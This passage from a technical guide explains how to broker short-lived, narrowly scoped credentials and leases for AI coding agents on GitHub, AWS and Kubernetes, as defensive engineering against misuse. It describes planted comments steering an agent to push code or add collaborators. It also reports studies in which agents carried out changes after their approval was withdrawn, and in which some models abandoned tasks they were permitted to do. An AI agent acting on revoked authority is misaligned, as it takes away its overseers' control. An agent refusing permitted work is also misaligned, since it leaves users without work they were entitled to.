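Hartman lists ways to issue credentials on several platforms. GitHub issues tokens for an installed app, AWS issues temporary keys for a role, and Google Cloud issues short-lived tokens for a service account (an identity that belongs to a program). Some other services support OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard way to trade a token for one with fewer permissions.

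### A GitHub token for one repository

The developer registers a GitHub App, which gives software its own identity on GitHub, and installs it on the account that owns the repository. The broker keeps the app's private key outside the sandbox. When the agent needs to open the pull request:

1. The broker uses the private key to sign a statement of the app's identity, in a format called a JSON Web Token (JWT).
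2. It sends the JWT to GitHub and asks for an installation token, naming the repository and the permissions it wants.
3. GitHub returns a token that expires an hour later.
4. The broker passes the token to the sandbox in `GH_TOKEN`, the variable that holds only a placeholder under credential injection.

The body of the request in step 2 is short:

```json
{
  "repositories": ["shop"],
  "permissions": {
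    "contents": "write",
    "pull_requests": "write"
  }
}
```

`gh` uses this token like any other and can pass it to git when git pushes the branch over HTTPS. The pull request appears under the app's name, so GitHub's records separate the agent's work from the developer's.

According to GitHub, deleting repositories and adding collaborators require a different permission, `administration`. If the agent follows a planted comment and tries to add a collaborator, GitHub refuses. But `contents` and `pull_requests` both cover merges, and the token request has no field for a branch. A token that can open a pull request may also be able to merge it or push straight to the main branch. The developer can prevent this with branch protection rules, which can require another person's approval before a change reaches that branch.

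By default, the token works in every repository the installation can reach and has all of the app's permissions. A broker should refuse to send a token request that doesn't specify both repositories and permissions. GitHub never gives a token more access than the app has, so installing the app only where agents work limits the damage from a mistake in the request or theft of the private key.

### An AWS session with two policies

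An AWS role has a trust policy, which lists who may use it, and a permissions policy, which lists what they may do. To start a temporary session, the broker calls `AssumeRole` and can attach a third policy, the session policy. If it does, the session can take only the actions that both the permissions policy and the session policy allow, according to AWS's *AssumeRole*.

Suppose the team already has a role for all its deployments, and the broker attaches a session policy for this task:

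| Action | Role's permissions policy | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the staging service | Allows it | Allows it | AWS permits it |
| Update the production service | Allows it | Doesn't mention it | AWS refuses it |
| Delete the staging database | Doesn't mention it | Allows it by mistake | AWS refuses it |

If the service runs on Amazon's Elastic Container Service, a correct session policy could be:

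```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ecs:UpdateService",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:ecs:eu-west-1:111122223333:service/staging/shop"
  }]
}
```

A session policy can narrow even a very powerful role. In one AWS example, it reduces an administrator's role to two actions on a single storage bucket. The broker can therefore write a policy for each task without creating a new role. Still, `ecs:UpdateService` can change other settings, such as how many copies of the service run, so the session allows more than deploying one approved build.

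The text of an AWS session policy can't exceed 2,048 characters, and AWS compresses it into a format with a separate size limit, so a grant that lists many resources may not fit. The session policy is optional, and without one the session has all of the role's permissions.

A less obvious exception involves resources that have their own policies, such as storage buckets. Let *I* be what the role's policy allows, *S* what the session policy allows, and *R* what the resource's policy allows. The symbol ∩ means "allowed by both" and ∪ means "allowed by either". According to AWS, the session's permissions depend on whom the resource's policy names:

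- If it names the role, the session gets (*I* ∩ *S*) ∪ (*R* ∩ *S*).
- If it names the session itself, the session gets (*I* ∩ *S*) ∪ *R*.

In the second case, the session policy doesn't limit what the resource's policy grants. The broker can avoid this by giving each session a new, unpredictable name. An explicit deny in the session policy also works, because AWS gives denies priority over allows.

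`AssumeRole` returns an access key ID, a secret key and a session token, which the broker can pass to `aws` in three environment variables. `aws` then signs its own requests, so a proxy doesn't have to re-sign them. Alternatively, `aws` can run a small external program that requests credentials from the broker through the scoped socket. `aws` checks the credentials file before it runs that program, so an old key left in the file would take precedence.

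A temporary credential can still be broad. AWS's `GetSessionToken` operation doesn't accept a session policy, so the broker cannot use it to limit a session to one service. A session can also assume another role if the policies permit it, and the new session has that role's permissions. The session policy above doesn't allow the session to assume another role.

### A Kubernetes token with an audience

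If the staging service runs on Kubernetes, the broker can mint a token for a service account with one command:

```
kubectl create token staging-deployer --namespace staging --duration 10m
```

The token's audience is the service that should accept it. By default this is the cluster's API server, which `kubectl` contacts to make changes. Kubernetes' *KEP-1205*, a design document, makes each recipient responsible for rejecting tokens meant for a different audience. If the agent sent its token to a secrets store that accepts only the audience `vault`, the store should refuse it. A token can have several audiences, but Red Hat's *TokenRequest* warns that this implies a high degree of trust between them. Any of them could use a token it received to access the others.

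The audience limits where the token works, but the token has all of the service account's permissions there, and the request that creates it has no field for reducing them. The administrator therefore needs to create a service account for this job alone, with a role that can update only the staging deployment. That role still allows changes to which secrets the program can read, as well as which build it runs, so it is safer to have the broker make the change through a typed request.

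`kubectl` accepts the token through its `--token` option or its configuration file. The file is safer because other processes can often see command-line arguments. The sandbox can have its own configuration file that contains only the cluster's address, its certificate authority and this token.

### How short the lifetimes can be

The AWS lifetimes come from AWS documentation, including its comparison of temporary-credential operations. The 10-minute minimum for Kubernetes comes from Red Hat's *Using bound service account tokens*, which covers OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes.

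| Credential | Shortest | Longest | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub installation token | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| AWS session from `AssumeRole` | 15 minutes | 1 to 12 hours, depending on the role's settings; 1 hour if the caller is itself using a role | 1 hour |
| AWS session from `GetFederationToken`, called by a user | 15 minutes | 36 hours | 12 hours |
| Kubernetes service-account token | 10 minutes | Depends on the cluster's settings | 1 hour |

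Hartman describes minted tokens that last from seconds to minutes, and the sample request in CB4A is for a 60-second credential. None of the services in the table issues a credential that short-lived. If the agent opens the pull request two minutes after it receives the GitHub token, the token remains valid for another 58 minutes unless the broker revokes it.

OpenShift's default maximum lifetime for a service account token is 2^32 seconds, or about 136 years, according to Red Hat's feature request *Allow users to set apiServerArguments --service-account-max-token-expiration*. Kubernetes may also issue a token that lasts longer than the broker requested. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* includes a sample token with a warning time about an hour after issue and an expiry date 365 days after issue. The broker should read the expiry time in the token and withhold any token that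 outlasts the grant.

### Adding restrictions with chained signatures

The methods above require an agent to ask the issuer for a narrower credential. An agent can narrow a token called a macaroon without asking anyone, which is useful when the agent passes part of a job to a sub-agent.

A macaroon uses HMAC, the same kind of signature that claw-wrap uses. Each signature becomes the key for the next one. If the broker's secret key is *K*, the chain for the pull request is:

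```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "task 17")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "repository = example/shop")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = open_pull_request")
```

The broker gives the agent the first two pieces of text and `s1`. The agent adds the third piece, calculates `s2`, and gives its sub-agent all three pieces of text and `s2`, but not `s1`. To remove or change the last restriction, the sub-agent would need `s1`, which it cannot calculate from `s2`.

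When the sub-agent makes a request, the broker recalculates the chain from *K*. If the result matches `s2`, the broker checks that the request satisfies every restriction. A sub-agent that adds a looser restriction gains no extra access, because the earlier restrictions still apply.

The agent still has `s1`, so it can request any operation in the repository that the broker allows for task 17. GitHub, AWS and Kubernetes also don't accept macaroons, so the broker has to check the chain and then use a credential that the service accepts. Biscuit, a related format, lets a recipient check the chain with a public key instead of the broker's secret.

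### Tokens that work only with a private key

GitHub's installation token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an internet standard from 2023, ties a token to a private key:

1. The client in the sandbox creates a private key for signing and a matching public key for checking signatures.
2. It sends the public key with its request for a token.
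3. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
4. For each later request, the client signs a short proof that includes the request's method and address, the time and a unique identifier.
5. The service checks the token, then checks that the key in the token matches the signature on the proof.

A thief who copies only the token cannot produce the proof. The developer can make the private key harder to steal too by keeping it in a separate process that only produces signatures, as an SSH agent does. Malicious code in the sandbox could still request signatures, but it couldn't take the key elsewhere.

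The bigger problem is that the service has to support checking the proof. GitHub's request for an installation token has no field for a public key. Kubernetes' *kubectl create token* describes `kubectl`'s `--token` option as taking a bearer token. A recorded `aws` request doesn't reveal the secret key, but the sandbox holds both the key and the session token, and a thief who copies them can normally use them from another computer.

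For services that don't support DPoP, Hartman proposes a proxy that checks the proof and then adds the real credential. The pull request and the deployment would both need this proxy. CB4A's minimum version includes neither DPoP nor the proxy, so it issues ordinary bearer tokens.

### A small broker and four threats

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, combined several of these methods in one small broker. They assume an attacker fully controls the model's output and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority a person gave it. They derive eight requirements. Authority must trace back to a person, only get narrower as agents pass it on, work only for its holder, expire soon, and be revocable before it expires. Keys must rotate, a log must record each action, and something outside the model must make the decisions.

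One paper compared four widely used systems for building or connecting agents against a set of authorisation requirements. The comparison was based on running LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and reading MCP's authorisation specification. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements by default, though none of them claims to be an authorisation system. MCP met one, short-lived tokens, and partly met several others. It ties each token to a particular server, which partly protects against theft, but it doesn't narrow authority when one agent delegates to another.

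Dantuluri and Sundi cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic that reached the same conclusion about LangGraph. Their assessment of MCP is less certain because they rate it twice, and the two ratings differ on key rotation, revocation and logging.

The broker is about 160 lines of Python. Each agent has its own cryptographic identity, and the broker ties every token to one identity. When an agent delegates work, the broker issues a new token with additional restrictions. The scheme resembles macaroons, except that the agent has to ask the broker for a new token each time it delegates. The broker also checks every tool call.

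The researchers compared the broker with a "default runtime" they wrote, which passes a single broad token to every agent and leaves its use up to the model. They tested both systems against four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, planted text that leads an agent to exceed its permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. The broker blocked all four attacks, each of which succeeded against the default runtime.

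The paper defines the confused deputy threat as an authorised agent using its authority for an attacker's purpose. The broker compares the tool and resource in a request with the token's restrictions, so it can block such misuse only when the action falls outside the grant. If planted text persuades the agent to deploy a bad build to the permitted staging service, the request looks the same as a legitimate one.

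The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its design, such as removing a restriction or using an expired token, and it accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. The second result suggests that the code handles malformed tokens correctly, but it provides little evidence about the strength of the signatures, because random guesses would almost never match a properly made HMAC.

In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 available actions under the default runtime and an average of 1.5 under the broker. The difference depends on how large the researchers made the simulated environment. They emphasise a more useful finding, that adding tools to the environment doesn't increase what the sub-agent can do with a narrow token.

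Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and each new token took about 5.4, so the checks themselves add almost no delay. A broker that obtains a token from GitHub or AWS also has to wait for a reply over the network, which would take much longer.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they built the broker, the default runtime and the tests. They haven't released the code. The tests didn't use a live model, and they haven't connected the broker to any of the systems they compared. Another test confirmed that a stolen token works if the thief can also present the victim's identity. The study is good evidence that a small program can enforce these rules, but it doesn't show how well the rules would work with real `gh` and `aws` commands.

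### CB4A's three delivery models

CB4A describes three ways for a broker to provide access. Hartman recommends minting tokens, or using a proxy when a service cannot mint them or check DPoP. He discourages the third method, credential wrapping, in which the broker gives the agent the long-lived credential and schedules it to be revoked when the task ends.

| | Proxy | Minting | Wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
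| What the agent receives | A session token that only the broker accepts | A temporary credential for the service | The long-lived credential |
| Route to the service | Every request passes through the broker | The agent calls the service directly | The agent calls the service directly |
| Services it works with | Any, according to Hartman | Those that issue short-lived tokens | Any |
| How long a leaked credential works | No service credential reaches the agent | Until it expires or the broker revokes it | Until revocation succeeds |

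Wrapping is hard to justify. If revocation fails, the agent, or anyone who copied the credential, keeps full access indefinitely. Hartman reserves wrapping for old services with no alternative, but he lists a proxy as working with any service in his own comparison. Where a tool's protocol prevents credential injection, a command proxy can usually run the tool outside the sandbox.

### Should the agent hold a token at all?

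Hartman argues for minting mainly on performance grounds. A proxy adds a second network connection to every request, becomes a bottleneck when many agents use it, and stops all access if it fails. With minting, the broker only has to issue the token. The major cloud providers already issue temporary credentials on a very large scale.

These reasons matter for a company with thousands of agents, but much less for a developer with one agent on a laptop. The agent's model typically takes far longer to choose a command than a local proxy takes to forward it. A minting broker can also stop work if it fails, because agents can't get new tokens. The claim in Hartman's comparison that minting has no single point of failure is true only while existing tokens remain valid.

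Hartman also objects that proxies must understand each service's requests. A proxy needs to understand them only if it checks what each request does. A broker that mints credentials cannot check the requests made with them, so the only limits are the ones the service offers. For example, GitHub's permissions cannot separate opening a pull request from merging it, but a broker can do so by offering a typed request for opening one.

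CB4A is also inconsistent about whether the agent may connect directly to a service. In its normal sequence, the agent uses the minted token directly with the service. But to prevent bypass, CB4A recommends blocking direct connections to brokered services, and it counts an agent calling a service directly with a legitimately obtained token as bypass. The draft suggests a relay that checks tokens before forwarding requests. This would resolve the contradiction but bring back the extra connection that minting was meant to avoid.

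The case for never giving the agent a credential is stronger for this task. If the agent never has the token, it cannot print it, send it to a stranger or keep using it after the task ends. The broker can also check each request when the agent makes it, as Surapani and colleagues recommend. However, some tools don't work through a proxy, and someone has to write each typed request.

A broker can issue a narrow credential and keep it, combining models that Hartman mostly treats as alternatives. For the pull request, the broker would obtain an installation token for `example/shop` and use it to run `gh` outside the sandbox. GitHub would then enforce the token's limits in addition to the broker's checks. For the deployment, the broker would start an AWS session limited to the staging service and run the update. If `aws` has to run inside the sandbox and the proxy can't re-sign its requests,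 giving the agent credentials for that 15-minute session is a reasonable second choice, and far safer than leaving the developer's own keys there.

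## Leases and how access ends

The AWS session for the staging deployment lasts at least 15 minutes, even if the deployment takes only one request. The developer may want the agent's access to end sooner, because the task is finished or the agent is doing something unexpected. The broker can end a lease at any time by changing its own record, but whether the agent also loses access depends on what the broker has already given it.

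### What a lease records

A lease for the deployment could look like this:

```json
{
  "lease_id": "lease-17-2",
  "holder": "agent-session-17",
  "operation": "deploy_build",
  "resource": "staging/shop",
  "issued_at": "2026-10-07T14:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T14:15:00Z",
  "uses_allowed": 1,
  "uses_taken": 0,
  "approved_by": "developer",
  "status": "granted"
}
```

negiadventures' *Capability Leases for AI Agents That Need Temporary Access* (2026), a blog post with sample code, proposes a similar record. It has no use count but adds the reason for the access. The post recommends five to fifteen minutes for most dangerous tasks. Another post, *Give Agents Capability Leases, Not Root Access*, adds limits on calls and retries.

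These fields only help if the broker or the tool checks them. The sample code in negiadventures checks the signature, expiry time, action, service and environment, but it doesn't compare the holder with the caller or check for revocation. Another agent could use a copied lease, and a revoked lease would pass until it expired. The post itself warns about tools that never check for revocation after the first validation.

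A lease goes through these states:

1. **Requested.** The agent names the operation and the resource, but has no access yet.
2. **Granted.** The broker or a person approves the request. The broker saves the record before it replies, so that a restart doesn't erase it.
3. **Used.** The broker checks the request against the lease and counts the use before it starts the deployment. If it counted afterwards, two simultaneous requests could both pass.
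4. **Renewed or expired.** The broker moves the expiry time later, or lets it pass and refuses further requests.
5. **Revoked.** The developer or the broker ends the lease early, for instance when the task finishes.

An expired or revoked lease should never become active again. If the agent still needs access, it has to request a new lease.

### Leasing the use of a credential or its value

With a lease on use, the broker keeps the credential and checks the lease each time the agent makes a request. A command proxy and credential injection can both work this way. When the lease ends, the broker refuses the next request, and the agent has no token that GitHub or AWS would accept.

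When the broker leases a value, it gives the agent the credential itself. GitHub doesn't check the broker's records, so a GitHub token keeps working after its lease expires, until GitHub rejects it.

agent-secrets, an open-source tool, leases values. According to ecosyste.ms' *agent-secrets*, a copy of the project's README, the command `secrets lease github_token` prints the stored token so that a script can put it in an environment variable. A lease lasts an hour by default and at most 24 hours. `secrets revoke --all` ends every lease in the tool's records, but if the stored token is the developer's ordinary `gh` token, the agent's copy could still work next week. The README objects to giving agents raw secrets partly because the only way to cut off access is to rotate everything, which means replacing each secret with a new one. After agent-secrets has leased out a secret, that is still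 the only way to cut it off.

The tool can run a command to rotate a secret. The README describes this as an optional part of emergency revocation. SkillsMP's *Secret Management for AI Agents*, a copy of the project's instructions for agents, says the command also runs when a lease expires. Rotation ends access only if the service rejects the old value. One sample command requests a new AWS session, which leaves the previous session valid until it expires.

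AutoControl's *Just-In-Time Credential Leases* describes a safer arrangement in a Python automation toolkit. Its `lease` function returns a token that stands for the secret, and `redeem` exchanges the token for the real value while the lease is valid. An agent's commands and MCP tools can create, check, list and revoke leases, but they don't include `redeem`, which only trusted Python code is meant to call.

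This separation fails if the agent can run its own Python code in the same process, because that code could call `redeem` too. The lease also has no effect once the trusted code has the value. In AutoControl's example, the code uses a password to connect to a database, and nothing in the example closes the connection when the lease expires.

A lease on a value works well if the broker can also revoke the credential at the service. HashiCorp's Vault can create a new database login or access key for each lease. HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* says Vault automatically revokes a lease when it expires, which invalidates the access keys. Revoking the token the agent used to log in to Vault also revokes every lease created with it, which is a convenient way to end access when a task finishes. But Vault's key-value store, which returns secrets that someone has put there, doesn't issue leases.

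fnox's *Credential leases*, the documentation for a tool that obtains temporary credentials, lists what happens to each type of credential:

| Credential | What revoking its lease does |
|---|---|
| AWS session | Changes only fnox's record; the session expires on its own |
| Google Cloud access token | Changes only fnox's record; the token expires on its own |
| GitHub user token | Changes only fnox's record; the token expires after about 8 hours |
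| GitHub App installation token | Revokes the token at GitHub |
| Cloudflare API token | Deletes the token at Cloudflare |
| Credential created by Vault | Revokes the lease in Vault |

The broker can revoke the installation token as soon as the pull request exists, so the token is valid for only a small part of its fixed one-hour lifetime. An AWS administrator can cut off a session by adding a policy that denies requests from older sessions of the role. This also blocks every other task using an older session of that role, so it is better to keep the AWS credential in the broker.

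### How much a stolen token can do

If a thief copies a token with lifetime *T* at a random moment, the time remaining is equally likely to be anything from zero to *T*, so the average is *T*/2. A 15-minute token has an average of 7.5 minutes (450 seconds) left. At 10 requests a second, the thief can make 4,500 requests on average and at most 9,000. For GitHub's one-hour token, the average is 18,000 and the maximum is 36,000.

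A random moment may be too optimistic. Malicious code that reads environment variables as soon as the agent starts gets a token with nearly its whole lifetime left. On the other hand, a thief who finds tokens in a published log may arrive late. If it takes the thief a time *d* to find and use the token, and *d* is shorter than *T*, the average time left is:

```
(T - d)² / 2T
```

After a delay of 10 minutes, two-thirds of stolen 15-minute tokens have already expired, and the average time left across all thefts falls to 50 seconds, enough for 500 requests. For one-hour tokens, the average is still enough for 12,500 requests.

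Automatic renewal can undo much of the benefit of a short lease. According to HashiCorp's *manage dynamic leases*, operators can renew a database login until it reaches a maximum lifetime. Renewal keeps the same login valid, so a stolen copy keeps working too. If renewals extend a 15-minute login to eight hours, a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for four hours on average.

Replacing the credential is safer, because each copy expires on its original schedule. fnox reuses a credential until it is within five minutes of expiring and then creates another. It therefore uses a 15-minute credential for only the first 10 minutes, and a thief who copies the credential during that time can use it for another 5 to 15 minutes. Replacement does not help against malicious code that stays in the sandbox, which can read each new value.

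The table assumes 10 requests a second unless the service enforces a lower rate.

| Arrangement | Average requests after theft | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute token | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| One-hour token | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| 15-minute token, replaced five minutes early | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Same login renewed for eight hours in total | 144,000 | 288,000 |
| 15-minute token with a limit of one request a second | 450 | 900 |
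| 15-minute token with a limit of 20 uses | 20 or fewer | 20 |

A use limit is the strongest of these, but in practice it needs a broker that sees every request and counts the uses, because GitHub's request for an installation token and AWS's `AssumeRole` have no field for a use count. A rate limit slows down bulk copying. At ten requests a second, a thief can copy 9,000 records one by one in 15 minutes. At one request a second, it takes two and a half hours, so a short-lived token expires long before the thief has finished.

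Since a single request can still do serious harm, time and use limits work best on a lease that already permits very little.

### When to renew and when to stop

Software often renews a lease as long as a program is running, whether or not the task needs the access. Spring's *Lease lifecycle management (renewal and revocation)*, older documentation for a library that connects Java applications to Vault, describes how the library renews a lease just before each expiry until it can no longer be renewed. The library revokes renewable leases when the application shuts down. If a developer turns this feature off, the credentials stay active after shutdown. An agent stuck in a loop may never shut down, so its lease needs an absolute limit like tsafe's.

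The broker can also end a lease when the work that required it is done. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, tested this in PORTICO, a program that controls which tools and files a coding agent can use. In one task, an agent changes a timeout setting in one file and needs temporary access to a second file. PORTICO grants that access when the agent requests it and revokes it when the tests pass.

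The comparison system gave the same access at the same times but never revoked it. Both systems completed the same tasks. PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse access after the related work had finished, while the comparison system allowed all 10. In a separate scripted test, PORTICO blocked all six writes and the comparison system allowed all six. These small tests show that the mechanism works, but they do not measure how often agents try to reuse old access in ordinary work.

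In the running example, the broker could end the permission to push when it opens the pull request. If a reviewer later asks for changes, the agent would need a new lease. That is a little inconvenient, but it stops a planted comment from making the agent push to the branch in the meantime.

### Agents that act on a withdrawn approval

An agent may read an approval, prepare a change and carry it out after someone has withdrawn the approval. The first version of *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, from July 2026, tested this case with 54 synthetic tasks, each run once unchanged and four times with an alteration that removed the authorisation. The agent achieved the requested result in 262 of 270 runs, but only 55 of those results were authorised. It went ahead in 207 of the 216 altered runs.

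The revised version of *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) attributes these figures to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, and tests four others. In 215 of the altered runs, the model received an explicit warning that its authorisation had failed and could only commit or abort. Gemma 4 31B and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never went ahead after the warning. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead four times, and Claude Fable 5 went ahead in eight of the 128 runs that its provider didn't refuse. However, GPT abandoned all 54 unchanged tasks, and Gemma and Sonnet abandoned more than half of theirs. The July figures are therefore weak evidence about stronger models, some of which had the opposite problem of stopping when they could have continued.

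A second study used 18 tasks closer to real work, which agents carried out on local services. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the service's owner withdrew the approval or changed one of its conditions. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with the agent completing the task without authorisation, on a service that didn't check authorisation. Each experimental condition had 36 runs, but Fable's figures again leave out refused runs.

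| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The three strongest models almost always obeyed a notice. A status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. A broker should therefore tell the agent when a lease ends rather than rely on it to check.

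Santos-Grueiro also had agents fix bugs and publish the results through a release service. In 12 runs with GPT, Fable and Sonnet, the owner revoked permission to publish to production, but the service didn't check for revocation and the agents published every time. A service that checked permission at the moment of publication blocked every revoked release and allowed all 12 authorised ones. When it blocked a release after a silent revocation, the agents published to staging instead in 11 of 12 runs, as their instructions allowed, and stopped in the other. A refusal doesn't have to end the task if the agent has a permitted alternative.

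In another test, an agent's program checked the approval and then sent a change to a separate service. The check caught approvals withdrawn beforehand but missed every one withdrawn between the check and the change. The service can prevent this with an atomic operation, which checks permission and makes the change in a single step. A team that runs its own release service can build this, but a broker cannot combine a check of its own lease with a change at GitHub. The broker should therefore check immediately before it sends the request and accept a short gap.

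When one service records approvals and another makes the change, the first can issue a single-use reservation that the second checks and uses up. Like other leased values, a reservation can keep working after the approval behind it is revoked. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, set to expire at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, but the reservation still worked until tick 12.

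A lease issued by one service and used by another can last slightly longer than intended if their clocks disagree. Santos-Grueiro proves that if each clock is within ε of a common time and the lease lasts τ, the second service can use it until at most τ + 2ε after issue. With clocks accurate to two seconds, a 15-minute lease could last at most 15 minutes and 4 seconds. The difference matters more for a lease of a few seconds, which a fast clock could end before the agent can use it.

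These studies used synthetic tasks or policies that Santos-Grueiro added. In the service study, the protected service and the scoring program applied the same rule, so the protected service was guaranteed to show no unauthorised changes. The results from the unprotected service are more informative because they depended on the models.

### When revocation is late or incomplete

A revocation may take time to reach every part of a service. If a server caches a token's valid status for 60 seconds, a thief making 10 requests a second can make up to 600 more after the broker revokes the token. The broker should treat access as open until the service confirms the revocation, and retry if it receives no confirmation.

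Vault has an option to delete a lease from its records even if revocation at the service fails. HashiCorp's *lease revoke* says the option is for secrets that someone has already removed by hand, and warns that Vault and the service can get out of sync. If an operator uses it just to clear an error, the login may still work but no longer appear among Vault's leases.

### Retries and crashes

A use limit is harder to enforce when the broker or agent can't tell whether an action succeeded. Suppose the agent asks to deploy a build, AWS starts the deployment, and the reply gets lost. The agent may ask again. If the broker issues a new single-use token for each request, the same approval can produce two deployments, even though each token is used only once.

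Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this semantic replay in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. They tested agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and changes to credentials. They ran each action with four kinds of uncertain outcome, three times per model family, for 10,152 runs in all. The agents made an equivalent request again in 39.8% of runs.

| Uncertain outcome | Runs with a repeated request |
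|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

Repeating a request after a lost reply can be sensible, so the broker has to make repetition safe. Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, ties each lease to the exact action, the user's confirmation and the number of permitted uses. A repeated request returns the existing lease instead of creating a new one. Each use goes through three states:

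1. **Issued.** The use is available, and the user can still revoke it.
2. **Prepared.** CapLease has reserved the use and created an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same if the request is repeated.
3. **Committed.** The service has confirmed the action, and CapLease has recorded its receipt.

If the system crashes in the prepared state, it sends the request again with the same key. A service that supports these keys returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action. In all 4,036 runs with repeated requests, the repeat could get a fresh token under ordinary single-use tokens, but never under CapLease. CapLease also prevented duplicate actions in 12,000 tests that killed and restarted its processes at 12 points. An ordinary server that kept the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting record rather than a special token format.

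CapLease cannot prevent duplicates if the service ignores the key. It also has to recognise when two differently worded requests mean the same thing, and in a test of 648 pairs, it failed to do so for 0.9% of equivalent requests. Typed requests make equivalents easier to recognise because the broker already defines every field. GitHub also prevents some duplicate pull requests by refusing a second open one between the same two branches.

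Revocation complicates recovery further. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) used scripted refunds to compare four ways to recover after an interruption. They ran 42 cases per method on each of two workflow systems, LangGraph and Temporal, and got the same results on both.

| What the recovering program does | Cases with no violation, of 42 | Correct completions |
|---|---|---|
| Sends again under the old permission, with a new key | 30 | 15 |
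| Checks current permission, then sends again with a new key | 36 | 15 |
| Sends again with the same key | 31 | 16 |
| Looks up the earlier request and never resends it | 42 | 21 |

Checking permission stopped new requests after revocation, but six requests that were still authorised caused duplicate refunds. Reusing the same key failed when the service didn't support keys or no longer stored them. Looking up the earlier request avoided both problems but left six cases unresolved, with the permitted use still reserved. The cases used no live model or real payment service. The researchers wrote both the methods and the program that scored them, and they work for Arya.ai, which sells a related product.

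The broker needs permission to look up an earlier deployment even after it has lost permission to start another. If it cannot determine what happened to the earlier one, it should keep the use marked as taken and ask the developer, because an empty search result may only mean that the first request has not arrived yet.

### Jobs and effects that outlast the lease

A short lease can interrupt legitimate work. Santos-Grueiro found that with 16 workers sharing one client process, almost no requests finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, because the median delay between reservation and use was 342 milliseconds. Giving each worker its own process raised completion to about 96% when the workers had separate targets. A broker should therefore measure the normal delay between grant and use before setting a very short expiry time.

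For longer jobs, the lease often needs to cover only the request that starts the work. AWS continues a deployment after it accepts the update, even if the session that requested it expires. The agent can check progress under a separate read-only lease. A broker that has to make several changes over half an hour can request a new lease for each one, so the developer can stop the job between steps.

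Delayed retries need more care. negiadventures describes a worker that retries an old job with a saved lease and performs an action that is no longer wanted. To prevent this, it proposes tying each lease to one run and one attempt, and rejecting any mismatch.

Revocation does not undo what the agent has already done. If the agent created a user account or an access key, that new credential has its own lifetime and may still work after the lease ends. A collaborator the agent added to a repository remains there. The staging service keeps running the build the agent deployed, with whatever permissions the service has. As Santos-Grueiro points out, details the agent has read from a file also stay in the conversation after access to the file is revoked.

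The broker can prevent the most serious cases by excluding operations that create accounts, credentials or permissions from ordinary leases. For other changes, it should record what the agent created or altered under each lease and what was there before. If the developer revokes the deployment lease because the build looks suspicious, they can then find the previous build in the record and restore it.

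## Deciding which requests to allow, and when to ask a person

A lease limits how long the agent has access, but the broker still has to decide whether each request falls within the lease. It does this using a policy, a set of rules that lists what the task may do. The broker can decide most requests from these rules alone, but a few are risky enough that the developer should approve them individually.

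### One decision, step by step

When the agent asks to deploy a build to staging, the broker does the following:

1. It identifies the task that sent the request, for instance by the socket that received it.
2. It parses the request into typed fields (here the operation, the service and the build) and refuses it if a field is missing or unfamiliar.
3. It looks for a rule that allows this operation on this service, and refuses the request if there isn't one.
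4. It narrows the grant to what the request needs, in this case one deployment of one build within 15 minutes.
5. If the rule calls for approval, it shows the narrowed request to the developer and waits for an answer.
6. It confirms that nothing relevant has changed since the approval, then carries out the deployment.
7. It records the request, the decision and the result.

The policy rules apply before the approval step, so the developer never has to judge a request that the policy forbids. Any narrowing of the request also happens before approval, so the developer approves the version that will run.

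Step 3 follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a different approach, an approval gate that blocks listed dangerous actions, allows listed low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. This is convenient because nobody has to predict every action the agent might need. But if the developer forgot to list production deployments as dangerous, someone in a hurry may approve the agent's request for one. If the broker refuses by default, the developer has to change the policy deliberately to allow the deployment, which is safer for a program that holds strong credentials.

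### A policy for the pull request and the deployment

This policy for the running example is in YAML, a text format for settings. It also lets the agent read the staging service's logs so it can check whether the deployment worked.

```yaml
task: task-17
expires_at: 2026-10-07T16:00:00Z

allow:
  - operation: push_branch
    repository: example/shop
    branch: agent/fix-417
  - operation: open_pull_request
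    repository: example/shop
    branch: agent/fix-417
    uses: 1
  - operation: read_logs
    service: staging/shop

ask_developer:
  - operation: deploy_build
    service: staging/shop
    uses: 1

after_use:
  read_logs:
    remove: [push_branch, open_pull_request]

otherwise: refuse
```

Suppose `example/shop` is a public repository and the staging logs contain customers' email addresses. The policy then gives these results:

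| Test | Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed request | Open a pull request in `example/shop` from `agent/fix-417` | Allow | It matches a rule and is the first use |
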